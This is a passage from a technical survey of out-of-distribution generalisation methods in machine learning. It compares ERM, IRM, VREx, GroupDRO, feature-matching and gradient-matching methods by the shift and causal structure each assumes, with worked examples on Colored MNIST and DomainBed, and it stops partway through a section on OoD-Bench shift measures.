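# Comparing Methods for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation by the Shift and Causal Structure They Assume

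## Distribution shift, domains and causal graphs

Distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. A model that reads chest scans may lose accuracy at a second hospital because the patients are older, the scanners are a different make, or the doctors use a different threshold for diagnosing disease. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training procedure, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. Low training loss is a reason to expect low loss on later data only if those data follow the same distribution.

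Researchers have proposed many alternatives to ERM, but a method that helps on one dataset often has no effect or does harm on another. Much of the work since 2019 tries to explain these differences by classifying shifts, either by which probabilities change or by the causal process that changes them.

### Generalisation and adaptation

A domain is one source or setting of data, such as a hospital or a camera. In domain generalisation, a model learns from labelled examples from several domains and must then predict well in a domain that supplied no training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes this from unsupervised domain adaptation, where unlabelled inputs from the target domain are available during training. An engineer can use those inputs to measure how the input distribution P(X) has changed and correct for it. In domain generalisation,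 the engineer has to assume that something stays the same across domains, and no training data can confirm that this holds in the unseen domain.

Adaptation is not always possible. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note that privacy law may prevent retraining, since the retrained model might memorise personal information, and that retraining takes power, memory and time.

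### Four statistical types of shift

The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

A change in each of the four factors has its own name. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, a hospital might apply a model to older patients than those in the training data, but patients with the same measurements have the same risk as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). When clinicians moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3, which are based on organ dysfunction instead of inflammation, the same measurements could be given a different label.

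Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed, as when a disease is more common in one region but produces the same symptoms everywhere. Conditional shift is a change in P(X | Y). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tumours that look different across scanners or demographic groups.

The types of shift overlap. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 50% chance of having the disease if 10% of patients have it, and a 90% chance if 50% do. Label shift alone has changed P(Y | X), although the disease itself works as before. This change can be corrected if the new prevalence is known, for example from an epidemiological study. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe the standard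 correction, which weights each training example by the ratio of the new to the old frequency of its label. They see no such formula for a change in how annotators assign labels, and suggest recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

Real changes can also be hard to classify. Abdelsamea and colleagues name scanner differences as a cause of covariate shift and imaging devices as a cause of conditional shift. Butler and colleagues list imaging equipment only under conditional shift, which they call "anti-causal features shift". Both classifications are defensible because a new scanner changes both P(X) and P(X | Y). Whether P(Y | X) stays the same depends on where the labels come from, which neither factorisation specifies.

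### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no cycles. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the probabilities of B, with everything else constant. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and often a strong one. Given the graph, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

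P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ P(Vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ)

Causal approaches to shift treat these factors as separate mechanisms, so that one can change while the others stay as they were.

Three small patterns determine which variables are independent. In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are associated through B. Castro and colleagues give the example hospital → age → image, where hospitals differ in the ages of their patients and age affects how the anatomy looks. Hospital and image are therefore associated, but not among patients of the same age. The same is true of two variables with a common cause, A ← B → C. If a disease causes both fever and a rash, the two signs are associated in the population but not among people who all have the disease.

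In a collider, A → B ← C, the reverse happens, and conditioning on the common effect B creates an association between its causes. Suppose two diseases are independent in the whole population, and that either one sends a person to hospital but nothing else does. Any inpatient without the first disease must then have the second. This is why data from a selected group of patients can mislead.

The rule of d-separation extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause blocks the path. A collider also blocks it, unless the conditioning set includes the collider or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the conditioning set.

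The rule applies to shifts once the domain E is added to the graph, with arrows into the mechanisms that differ between domains. P(Y | X) is then the same in every domain if conditioning on X separates Y from E. Conditioning on X separates them in E → X → Y, where X is the middle of a chain, but not in E → X ← Y, where X is a collider. In the scanner example, the domain has an arrow into the image in both graphs, but P(Y | X) stays the same in the first and can change in the second.

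### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The two graphs differ in whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) drew this distinction for machine learning. In its example of anti-causal prediction, a person's intention to write a 7 produces a handwritten image, and a model must recover the 7 from that image.

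Their argument relies on the independence of mechanism and cause. In causal prediction, P(Y | X) is the mechanism, so a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect P(Y | X) to change. In anti-causal prediction, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) depends on both that mechanism and P(Y), so it changes whenever the label frequencies do, as in the prevalence arithmetic above. They caution that even in the causal direction, a model fitted to finite data may follow a simple rule that works where training inputs were plentiful but fails where the new inputs lie.

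Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. Predicting a radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan is causal because the outline would change, whereas predicting a biopsy result is anti-causal because the result would not. The same skin photographs can be used for either kind of problem, depending on whether the label is a dermatologist's visual rating or a laboratory result. The test is harder to apply to some labels, such as a radiology report written by someone who may have seen the patient's blood tests as well as the image.

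### One statistical pattern, several causes

Butler and colleagues open with an invented case that shows what goes wrong when investigators look only at the statistics. A model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital where it was built and badly at a second one. The investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently at the second hospital, so they try importance weighting. This gives each training patient the weight p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that kinds of patient more common at the second hospital count for more, but it barely improves accuracy.

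The hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. Importance weighting assumes that a given reading means the same thing at both hospitals. That assumption fails here, so reweighting the old readings cannot supply the right relation, and the measurements need to be calibrated instead. If the monitors had been the same and the second hospital had admitted older patients, the investigators could have seen a similar difference in P(X), and weighting would have been sensible.

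The case is fictional, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but the ambiguity is general. Butler and colleagues show that covariate shift can arise from several different graphs. A change in P(Y | X) may also have several causes: an altered mechanism, a hidden common cause whose distribution has changed, or selective recording of patients. Each needs a different remedy.

### The coloured digits

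Many papers test their ideas on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. Randomly flipping this label with probability 25% gives the final label, so digit shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain. Each image is then coloured red or green according to its final label, with random flips so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

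*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the problem easy to work by hand. Take an image whose shape points to label 1 and whose colour points to label 0, and let the two labels be equally common. In the domain where colour agrees 80% of the time, the probability of label 1 is

(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

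The same calculation gives 25% in the other training domain and 96% in the test domain. In both training domains, the best guess is to follow the colour whenever the two bits disagree. That rule is right an average of 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain.

Neural network results roughly match the arithmetic. In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The same paper proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method designed to learn a representation φ(X) on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% ceiling for any predictor that uses shape alone.

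The relevant part of the graph is shape → Y → colour ← E. Colour is a collider between the label Y and the domain E, so conditioning on it makes them dependent. Conditioning on shape alone leaves them independent, so shape is a stable predictor, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every domain.

The same association between colour and label can also arise from selection or from a common cause. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a version in which colour is random at first and a selection step then keeps mostly the images whose colour matches the label. Colour again agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, but P(Y | X) is now constant across domains. ERM and IRM performed similarly on this version, whereas IRM did clearly better on the original anti-causal one. In a third version, where a common cause links colour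 and label, IRM's error was 45% against 70% for ERM, which is still little better than guessing. The selection version also drops the 25% label noise, so that shape alone determines the label, which makes the comparison with the original imperfect.

### The DomainBed result

Specialised methods can beat ERM by some 50 points on coloured digits. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether such methods also beat it elsewhere, using DomainBed, a common test suite for domain generalisation. They ran nine algorithms, ERM among them, on seven image datasets, including coloured digits, rotated digits, wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

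They also compared three ways of choosing among the trained models. One used held-out data from the training domains, another left out each training domain in turn, and an "oracle" used data from the test domain, which would not be available in practice. With held-out training data, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, had the highest average at 67.2%, and the weakest method averaged 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

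ERM also outperformed the best previously published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attributed this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledged that other methods might also benefit from these.

The largest gains over ERM were on coloured digits, and they depended on how models were selected. With the oracle, IRM averaged 70.2% over the hidden domains and ERM 58.5%. When models were selected by leaving out each training domain in turn, MMD, another method that matches feature distributions across domains, scored 42.6% and ERM 34.2%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. When they were selected on held-out training data, every method scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, presumably because models that rely on colour do well on such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that in the other six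 datasets, the domain changes the images but probably not the true relation between image and label. This is close to covariate shift, where ERM and IRM reach the same solution given enough data, as Ahuja and colleagues proved.

Results from 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective significantly better than ERM; the largest gain was 0.8 points. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets with a frozen feature extractor. But in a check on one held-out domain with the whole network trained, its method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

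There are counterexamples. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8%, IRM at 81.1% and several newer methods between 85.2% and 87.3% on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The highest score belongs to a mixture-of-experts network, though, so architecture may account for part of the gap.

An average over seven datasets can also hide the fact that a method suits one kind of shift and not another. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) found that IRM clearly beat ERM on digits whose colour shifted between domains, but that the advantage disappeared when the domains differed in rotation instead.

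## What each family of methods holds fixed across domains

Most methods for domain generalisation keep the ERM loss and add a penalty to it. The network has two parts. A feature extractor turns an input x into a representation φ(x), and a classifier w, usually a single linear layer, turns the representation into a prediction. With K training domains, and Rₑ for the average loss in domain e, the objective has the form

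(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ + λ · penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ERM, provided the domains are of equal size.

The families differ in what they try to make equal. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) list five possibilities: the distribution of the features, their distribution within each class, the relation between features and label, the classifier with the lowest loss, and, in data augmentation, the features of an input and its altered copies. They point out that these requirements often contradict each other. Two methods that are both said to learn "invariant" features can therefore train the same network towards conflicting goals.

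### Equal feature distributions: MMD, CORAL and DANN

The independence constraint φ ⊥ E requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain, so φ(x) carries no information about which domain x came from. Kaur and colleagues list three algorithms designed to enforce this constraint using different statistics.

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares averages. In its simplest form, the penalty for two domains is ‖E[φ(x) | e] − E[φ(x) | e′]‖². Two distributions can share an average and still differ, so practical versions use a kernel k, which scores the similarity of two representations:

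MMD² = E[k(h, h′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2 E[k(h, g)]

Here h and h′ are the representations of two random examples from one domain, and g and g′ are the same for the other domain. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch from each domain and computes the average similarity within and between the batches. It then adjusts φ so that examples from different domains are as similar to each other as examples from the same domain.

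CORAL (correlation alignment) computes the covariance matrix Cₑ of the features in each domain and penalises ‖Cₑ − Cₑ′‖²_F, the sum of squared differences between matching entries. The penalty takes little compute, but it doesn't detect differences in the shape of the distributions that leave the covariances unchanged.

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier h to guess the domain from φ(x). With L_d for the loss of that guess, the network minimises

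(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) − λ · min_h L_d(h∘φ)

Each step first updates h to predict the domain better, then updates the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise L_d. If φ(x) is independent of the domain and the two domains are equally common, the lowest expected L_d is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which h reaches by giving each domain a probability of 50%. A loss at that level is weak evidence of independence, because h may be a poor classifier.

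A constant representation satisfies φ ⊥ E but is useless for prediction, so training also needs the label loss. Satisfying φ ⊥ E with a low label loss still does not guarantee accurate predictions in a domain without labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input variable, x. In the first domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the second, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain.

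Now suppose φ adds 1 to every input from the first domain and subtracts 1 from every input from the second. The two feature distributions then match exactly, since both are uniform between 0 and 1. But label 1 occupies the upper half of that interval in the first domain and the lower half in the second. Any prediction at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so a classifier with no errors in the first has an error of 100% in the second. This would be obvious with labels from both domains, but in domain generalisation no labels are available from the unseen domain.

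### Equal feature distributions within each class: conditional MMD and CDANN

The constraint φ ⊥ E | Y compares like with like. Conditional MMD computes the average representation for each class in each domain and penalises the differences:

Σ_y ‖E[φ(x) | e, Y = y] − E[φ(x) | e′, Y = y]‖²

In the case above, the average feature for label 1 is 0.75 in the first domain and 0.25 in the second, so this penalty would be large even though the plain penalty is zero.

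CDANN is the conditional version of DANN. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, it trains one domain classifier for each class and one more on data weighted so that every class counts equally, in addition to the classifier that predicts the label. It allows the overall distribution of features to vary between domains when the class frequencies do. However, the comparison uses labels from every domain, and the estimate for a class is noisy if some domain has few examples of it.

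### Equal relation between features and label: IRM and VREx

The constraint Y ⊥ E | φ requires P(Y | φ) to be the same in every domain. Checking the conditional distribution at every value of a high-dimensional φ is impractical, so the common methods instead use conditions that the constraint implies.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that, for squared loss and cross-entropy, requiring one classifier w to be optimal in every domain means that the average label E[Y | φ(x)] is the same across domains wherever their representations overlap. Solving the exact problem takes a lot of computation, because each candidate φ requires finding the best classifier separately in each domain. Penalising the distance between w and each domain's best classifier fails for a different reason. When φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier gives that feature a very large weight, so the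 penalty becomes very large near the invariant solution, where it should be small.

The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network f as the representation and fixes the classifier at the number 1:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σₑ [dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1]²

To compute the penalty, the algorithm multiplies the network's outputs by w = 1, measures the loss in one domain and differentiates it with respect to w. A nonzero slope means that scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in that domain. The penalty for each domain is the square of this slope. The algorithm estimates it by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches, because squaring the slope from a single batch would overestimate the penalty on average.

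The same paper has a regression example that makes the differences between methods easy to see:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, while regressing on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. For squared loss, the slope in IRMv1 is −2E[(Y − f)·f]. Among linear predictors, only f = X₁ and f = 0 make this slope zero in both domains. X₁ has the lower loss, so IRM with a large λ selects it. Matching feature distributions would rule out X₁ because its variance doubles between the domains.

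VREx (variance risk extrapolation), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, needs only the loss in each domain:

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_K)

If the loss on the coloured digits is the share of wrong answers, a model that follows colour has losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training domains, and a model that follows shape has a loss of 0.25 in both. The losses sum to 0.30 for colour and 0.50 for shape, but their variance is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape. The VREx objective is therefore lower for the shape model once β exceeds 80.

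Kaur and colleagues group VREx with IRM under Y ⊥ E | φ, but equal losses are a different condition, as the regression example shows. Predicting with X₁ gives a loss of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, because Y is noisier there. Predicting Y as X₂ gives a loss of 1 in both. VREx therefore selects X₂ at any β, and this predictor fails badly in a domain where something else sets X₂. The VREx paper acknowledges this weakness and reports poor results for the method on tasks of this kind.

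VREx has an advantage over IRM when the frequency of inputs also differs across domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested coloured digits whose domains differed in the mix of classes, digits or shades as well as in the link between colour and label. With strong imbalance, IRM never beat random guessing in 340 random hyperparameter settings. VREx beat it in 4.4% of trials when classes were imbalanced, 23.7% when digits were and 2.0% when shades were, so it still depended heavily on tuning.

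### A feature that satisfies two constraints and violates another

Suppose that 20% of examples have label 1 in one domain and 50% do in another, and that a feature φ always equals the label, which makes it a perfect predictor. This feature satisfies φ ⊥ E | Y because it never varies among examples with the same label, and Y ⊥ E | φ because it determines the label in every domain. But it violates φ ⊥ E, because φ = 1 for 20% of examples in one domain and 50% in the other.

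Enforcing φ ⊥ E has a cost that no amount of data or tuning can remove. A classifier that sees only such a representation must predict label 1 equally often in both domains; call that rate p. If 20% of examples are positive and the classifier marks a share p as positive, at least |p − 0.2| of its answers are wrong. Over the two domains,

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p − 0.2| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.3

The classifier's error rates in the two domains sum to at least 30 percentage points, whether it makes all its errors in one domain or splits them. To reach this minimum, the classifier would need some further input that reveals the domain, so that it could make its mistakes selectively. If the input contains only the perfect feature, only a constant representation satisfies φ ⊥ E. The best constant guess, label 0, then has error rates of 20% and 50%, a total of 70 points.

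Research on fairness reached the same inequality for population groups instead of domains. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proved that when predictions are independent of the group and the labels contain no noise, the average absolute errors of two groups sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between their label distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's labels would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For a binary label, it equals the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels, here 0.3. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds that requiring equal error rates, unlike requiring equal rates of positive predictions, still allows a perfect predictor.

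Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that covers imperfect matching. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) writes it as

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(φ))²

where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains, applied to the labels and to the features, and d(Y) is at least as large as d(φ). With rates of 20% and 50% and perfectly matched features, it guarantees less than 4 points of error, far below the 30 from direct counting. Its value is in showing the direction: the closer the match between features, the higher the floor. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimising training error are fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

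An engineer who has labels in every training domain can resample the data until the label rates agree, and a perfect feature then satisfies all three constraints in training. Real features are imperfect, and an imperfect feature can also satisfy one of φ ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E | φ without satisfying the other. The disease sign in the earlier prevalence example satisfies the first but violates the second whenever prevalence differs between domains.

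### Low loss in the worst group: GroupDRO

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) imposes no independence. It minimises the highest loss over a set of distributions that the model might face. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply it to groups g = 1, …, m of the training data:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

Minimising the largest group loss protects against any future mixture of the groups, since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. When it processes an example from group g, it multiplies q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the network, scaled by q_g. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them.

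The choice of groups determines what GroupDRO can remove. If each training domain of the coloured digits is one group, predicting from colour has a worst-group error of 20% and predicting from shape has one of 25%, so GroupDRO favours colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that it reached only 22.3% accuracy in the test domain. Sagawa and colleagues instead form one group for each combination of attribute and label. Predicting from colour is then wrong for every example in the two groups where colour and label disagree, while predicting from shape is wrong for 25% of examples in each of the four groups. GroupDRO therefore favours shape, but forming these groups requires a record of each example's colour.

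The minimax version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, seeks similar protection using only domain labels, by allowing negative weights on the domain losses. A weight of 2 on the worse training domain and −1 on the better one gives colour a loss of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, the loss it would have in a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time. Shape's loss is still 25%, so MM-REx selects shape. The extrapolation works because the unseen domain continues the trend between the two training domains.

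GroupDRO also has little effect when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is nothing left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly in the test. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, which prevents a perfect fit, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C a constant to tune, raised GroupDRO's accuracy to 87.8%. The added term compensates for small groups tending to do worse in the test than in training.

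Fixed weights are simpler, but they can give too little weight to groups that are hard to learn. In a test on whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Sagawa and colleagues weighted all groups equally, regardless of size. Accuracy in the worst group was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for GroupDRO.

### Similar gradients: Fish, IGA, Fishr and CMA

The gradient of the loss in a domain shows how that loss responds to each parameter of the network. At a minimum of the average loss, the domains' gradients average to zero. If gradient matching also makes them equal, each must be zero, so to first order no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss in any domain. Gradient matching is therefore close to IRM, which requires the same of the classifier.

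Zhang and colleagues describe several versions:

- Fish subtracts λ times the average inner product Gₑ · Gₑ′ over pairs of domains, which rewards gradients that point the same way.
- IGA (inter-gradient alignment) adds λ times the variance of each gradient component across domains, summed over the components.
- AND-mask has no penalty. At each step it sets to zero any gradient component whose sign is inconsistent across domains.
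- Fishr computes how much the gradients of single examples vary within each domain, and penalises differences in that variance between domains.

For two domains with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), Fish computes an inner product of 3 and IGA computes a variance of 1. AND-mask keeps the first component and sets the second to zero.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, explain IRM and these methods without a causal graph. They argue that assumptions about the graph are often too restrictive, and hard to verify when some common causes are unobserved. Their starting point is the transfer measure, which takes all classifiers that do nearly as well as possible in training and asks how much further from the best any of them could fall in the target domain. They prove that differences between the training domains in their gradients, Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) and higher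 derivatives limit this measure. Their algorithm, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), penalises the first two:

(1/K) Σₑ [ Rₑ + α‖Gₑ − Ḡ‖² + β‖Hₑ − H̄‖²_F ]

Ḡ and H̄ are averages over the domains. CMA takes derivatives only with respect to the final linear layer, which it can calculate directly from the features φ and the predicted probabilities p. The Hessian for one example is (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ φφᵀ, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Covariances are also built from averages of φφᵀ, so Chen and colleagues describe CORAL as approximate Hessian matching. The Hessian grows quickly with the number of classes. On a dataset with 65 classes, the fast version of CMA needed about 75 GB of memory, and a slower version needed under 14 GB.

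The theory behind CMA assumes that the target domain is a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, but the training domains would have to include the right components. The coloured digits violate the assumption, because colour and label agree 80% and 90% of the time in the training domains, and no mixture of these can match the target domain's 10%. CMA still outscored ERM by 8 points on this dataset when Chen and colleagues selected models on test-domain data, a gain the theory does not explain. That gain accounts for most of CMA's 2.3-point average lead across five datasets.

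### Equal features for altered inputs: data augmentation

Data augmentation changes an input in a way that should not affect the label, such as brightening a photograph. An engineer can add the altered copies t(x) to the training data under the same label, or penalise any change in the representation:

R(f) + λ · E‖φ(x) − φ(t(x))‖²

Variants compare the classifier's raw scores or its probabilities instead of φ. None of them needs domain labels or a record of the spurious factor Z, but the engineer has to know which changes don't change the label. In a photograph of a retina, for example, the engineer can safely change the lighting but not the number of damaged blood vessels. Even a change of colour can affect the label, since a bird of a different colour may be a different species.

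Wang and Veitch prove that if the alterations preserve the label and cover every value of Z, enforcing φ(x) = φ(t(x)) exactly gives the best predictor that Z cannot influence. This holds for every causal graph they consider. Adding the altered copies to the training data is enough only if no part of the input depends on both Z and the label. They call such complete augmentation the gold standard, but concede that it is generally impossible because nobody has a full list of the spurious factors.

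In practice, the choice of alteration matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a few hundred pairs of original photographs and copies with replaced backgrounds brought significant gains, while pairs made by cropping, scaling or flipping did not. The theorem would suggest this result if background was the spurious factor, since flipping an image keeps its background.

### The causal framework of Zhang and colleagues

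Zhang and colleagues derive most of these methods from one model of how data arise. Core factors X_c, such as the shape of an animal, determine the label. Core and spurious factors together produce the input:

Y ← X_c → X ← Z

The two arrows into X and the arrow into Y represent mechanisms that stay the same in every domain. The joint distribution of X_c and Z, including any association between them, may change. A predictor is causal-invariant if it gives the same output for any two inputs that share their core factors. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a predictor is optimal in a new domain if it also minimises the training loss and all the core factors in the new domain were present in training. The last condition is needed because ignoring a desert background does not help a model recognise a camel if it has never seen one.

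The spurious factors Z are hidden, so imposing this invariance directly requires pairs of inputs that differ only in Z. Methods with data from several domains can impose its consequences instead. If X_c has the same distribution in every domain, is not caused by Z and shares no common cause with Z, then a causal-invariant predictor has equal losses across domains, as in VREx, and a causal-invariant feature extractor has equal feature distributions, as in MMD, CORAL and DANN. Gradients are also equal across domains if the invariance holds under small changes to the parameters. The same classifier is best in every domain, as in IRM, if the features depend only on X_c and the factors determine the input without noise.

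For CDANN, Zhang and colleagues reverse the arrow between X_c and Y and let label frequencies vary. CDANN then has to match feature distributions only within each class. The 20%/50% example fits this setup, because the distribution of the core factor changes with the label rate, so equal overall feature distributions are the wrong target. Varying label frequencies also limit what CDANN can achieve, because a predictor with the right features still carries over the label frequencies of its training data.

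Causal invariance leads to equal losses or matching features, but a model can have either without being causal-invariant, as the constant representation and the predictor X₂ show. The framework explains what invariance a low value of each penalty could reflect, but it does not guarantee that minimising the penalty produces that invariance. It includes no such derivation for GroupDRO, which appears only as the method from which VREx developed. Data augmentation can either supply the pairs that differ only in Z or widen the range of combinations in the training data until it covers those in the new domain.

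The table lists what each method equalises and what it needs besides inputs and class labels. Methods that compare domains can also compare groups with different values of an attribute, if the dataset records one.

| Method | Quantity held fixed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Average features, usually through a kernel | Domain labels |
| CORAL | Covariance of features | Domain labels |
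| DANN | Feature distribution, as judged by a domain classifier | Domain labels |
| Conditional MMD, CDANN | Feature distribution within each class | Domain labels |
| IRM | Classifier with the lowest loss | Domain labels |
| VREx | Average loss | Domain labels |
| GroupDRO | None; minimises the highest group loss | Attribute labels, or domain labels if domains are the groups |
| Fish, IGA, AND-mask | Gradient of the loss, or its direction or signs | Domain labels |
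| Fishr | Variance of single-example gradients | Domain labels |
| CMA | Gradient and Hessian for the final layer | Domain labels |
| Data augmentation | Label of an input and its altered copies, or also their features | Neither, but knowledge of which changes preserve the label |

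## Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

DomainBed averages results over datasets with different kinds of shift between domains. Its sketches and photographs look very different, while its coloured digits look alike in every domain and only the relation between colour and label changes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) suggested in *OoD-Bench* that most methods help with at most one of these kinds of shift, which would explain why the methods looked no better than ERM overall. They use "diversity shift" for the appearance of new features and "correlation shift" for a change in the relation between features and labels. They defined a measure of each, estimated both on a range of image datasets, and compared 16 algorithms on those datasets.

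### Definitions and worked values

Their causal graph is Y ← X_c → X ← Z, which Zhang and colleagues later used. Only the core factors X_c determine the label in this graph, so an aeroplane gets the label "airplane" regardless of its colour or whether it is flying or parked.

Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Ye and colleagues assume that every value of the core factors occurs in both, with the same relation to the label, and that label frequencies are equal. They then split the values of the spurious factors into two sets:

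S = {z : p(z) · q(z) = 0}
T = {z : p(z) · q(z) ≠ 0}

S holds the values that at least one dataset lacks, and T holds the values that occur in both. Diversity shift is the share of the data with values in S, averaged over the two datasets:

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

Correlation shift is the change in label probabilities for values in T:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

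The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

Take coloured digits with one training domain, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a test domain where it agrees 10% of the time. If the two labels are equally common, half the digits are red in each domain, so the square root is 0.5. Among red digits, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, and the same is true of green digits:

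D_cor = ½ × [0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8)] = 0.8

Both colours occur in both domains, so S contributes nothing and D_div = 0.

Now suppose that every training digit is upright and every test digit is rotated by 60°. No angle occurs in both domains, so D_cor = 0 and

D_div = ½ × (|1 − 0| + |0 − 1|) = 1

D_div and D_cor cannot sum to more than 1, because √(pq) is never larger than the average of p and q, so a high value of one forces the other to be low. For example, if the test digits have both reversed colours and a new angle, every combination of colour and angle is new. Over these combinations, D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0, even though a model that relies on colour would fail for the same reason as before.

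Some changes affect neither measure. Suppose 90% of the training photographs and 10% of the test photographs show daytime scenes, and the label is unrelated to the time of day. Both datasets contain day and night scenes, and the label probabilities are the same in both, so both measures are zero. Other researchers treat this case separately, as low-data drift.

Datasets with the same D_cor can also have different causal graphs, because the formula uses only the frequencies of z and of the labels given z. Ahuja and colleagues compared a coloured-digit dataset in which the label causes the colour with one in which a selection step links the two. D_cor is 0.75 for both when the training domains are pooled. But IRM clearly beat ERM only when the label caused the colour, so D_cor alone cannot show whether IRM will help.

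### Estimating the measures from data

Most datasets have no record of their spurious factors. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate the measures over features that a network learns:

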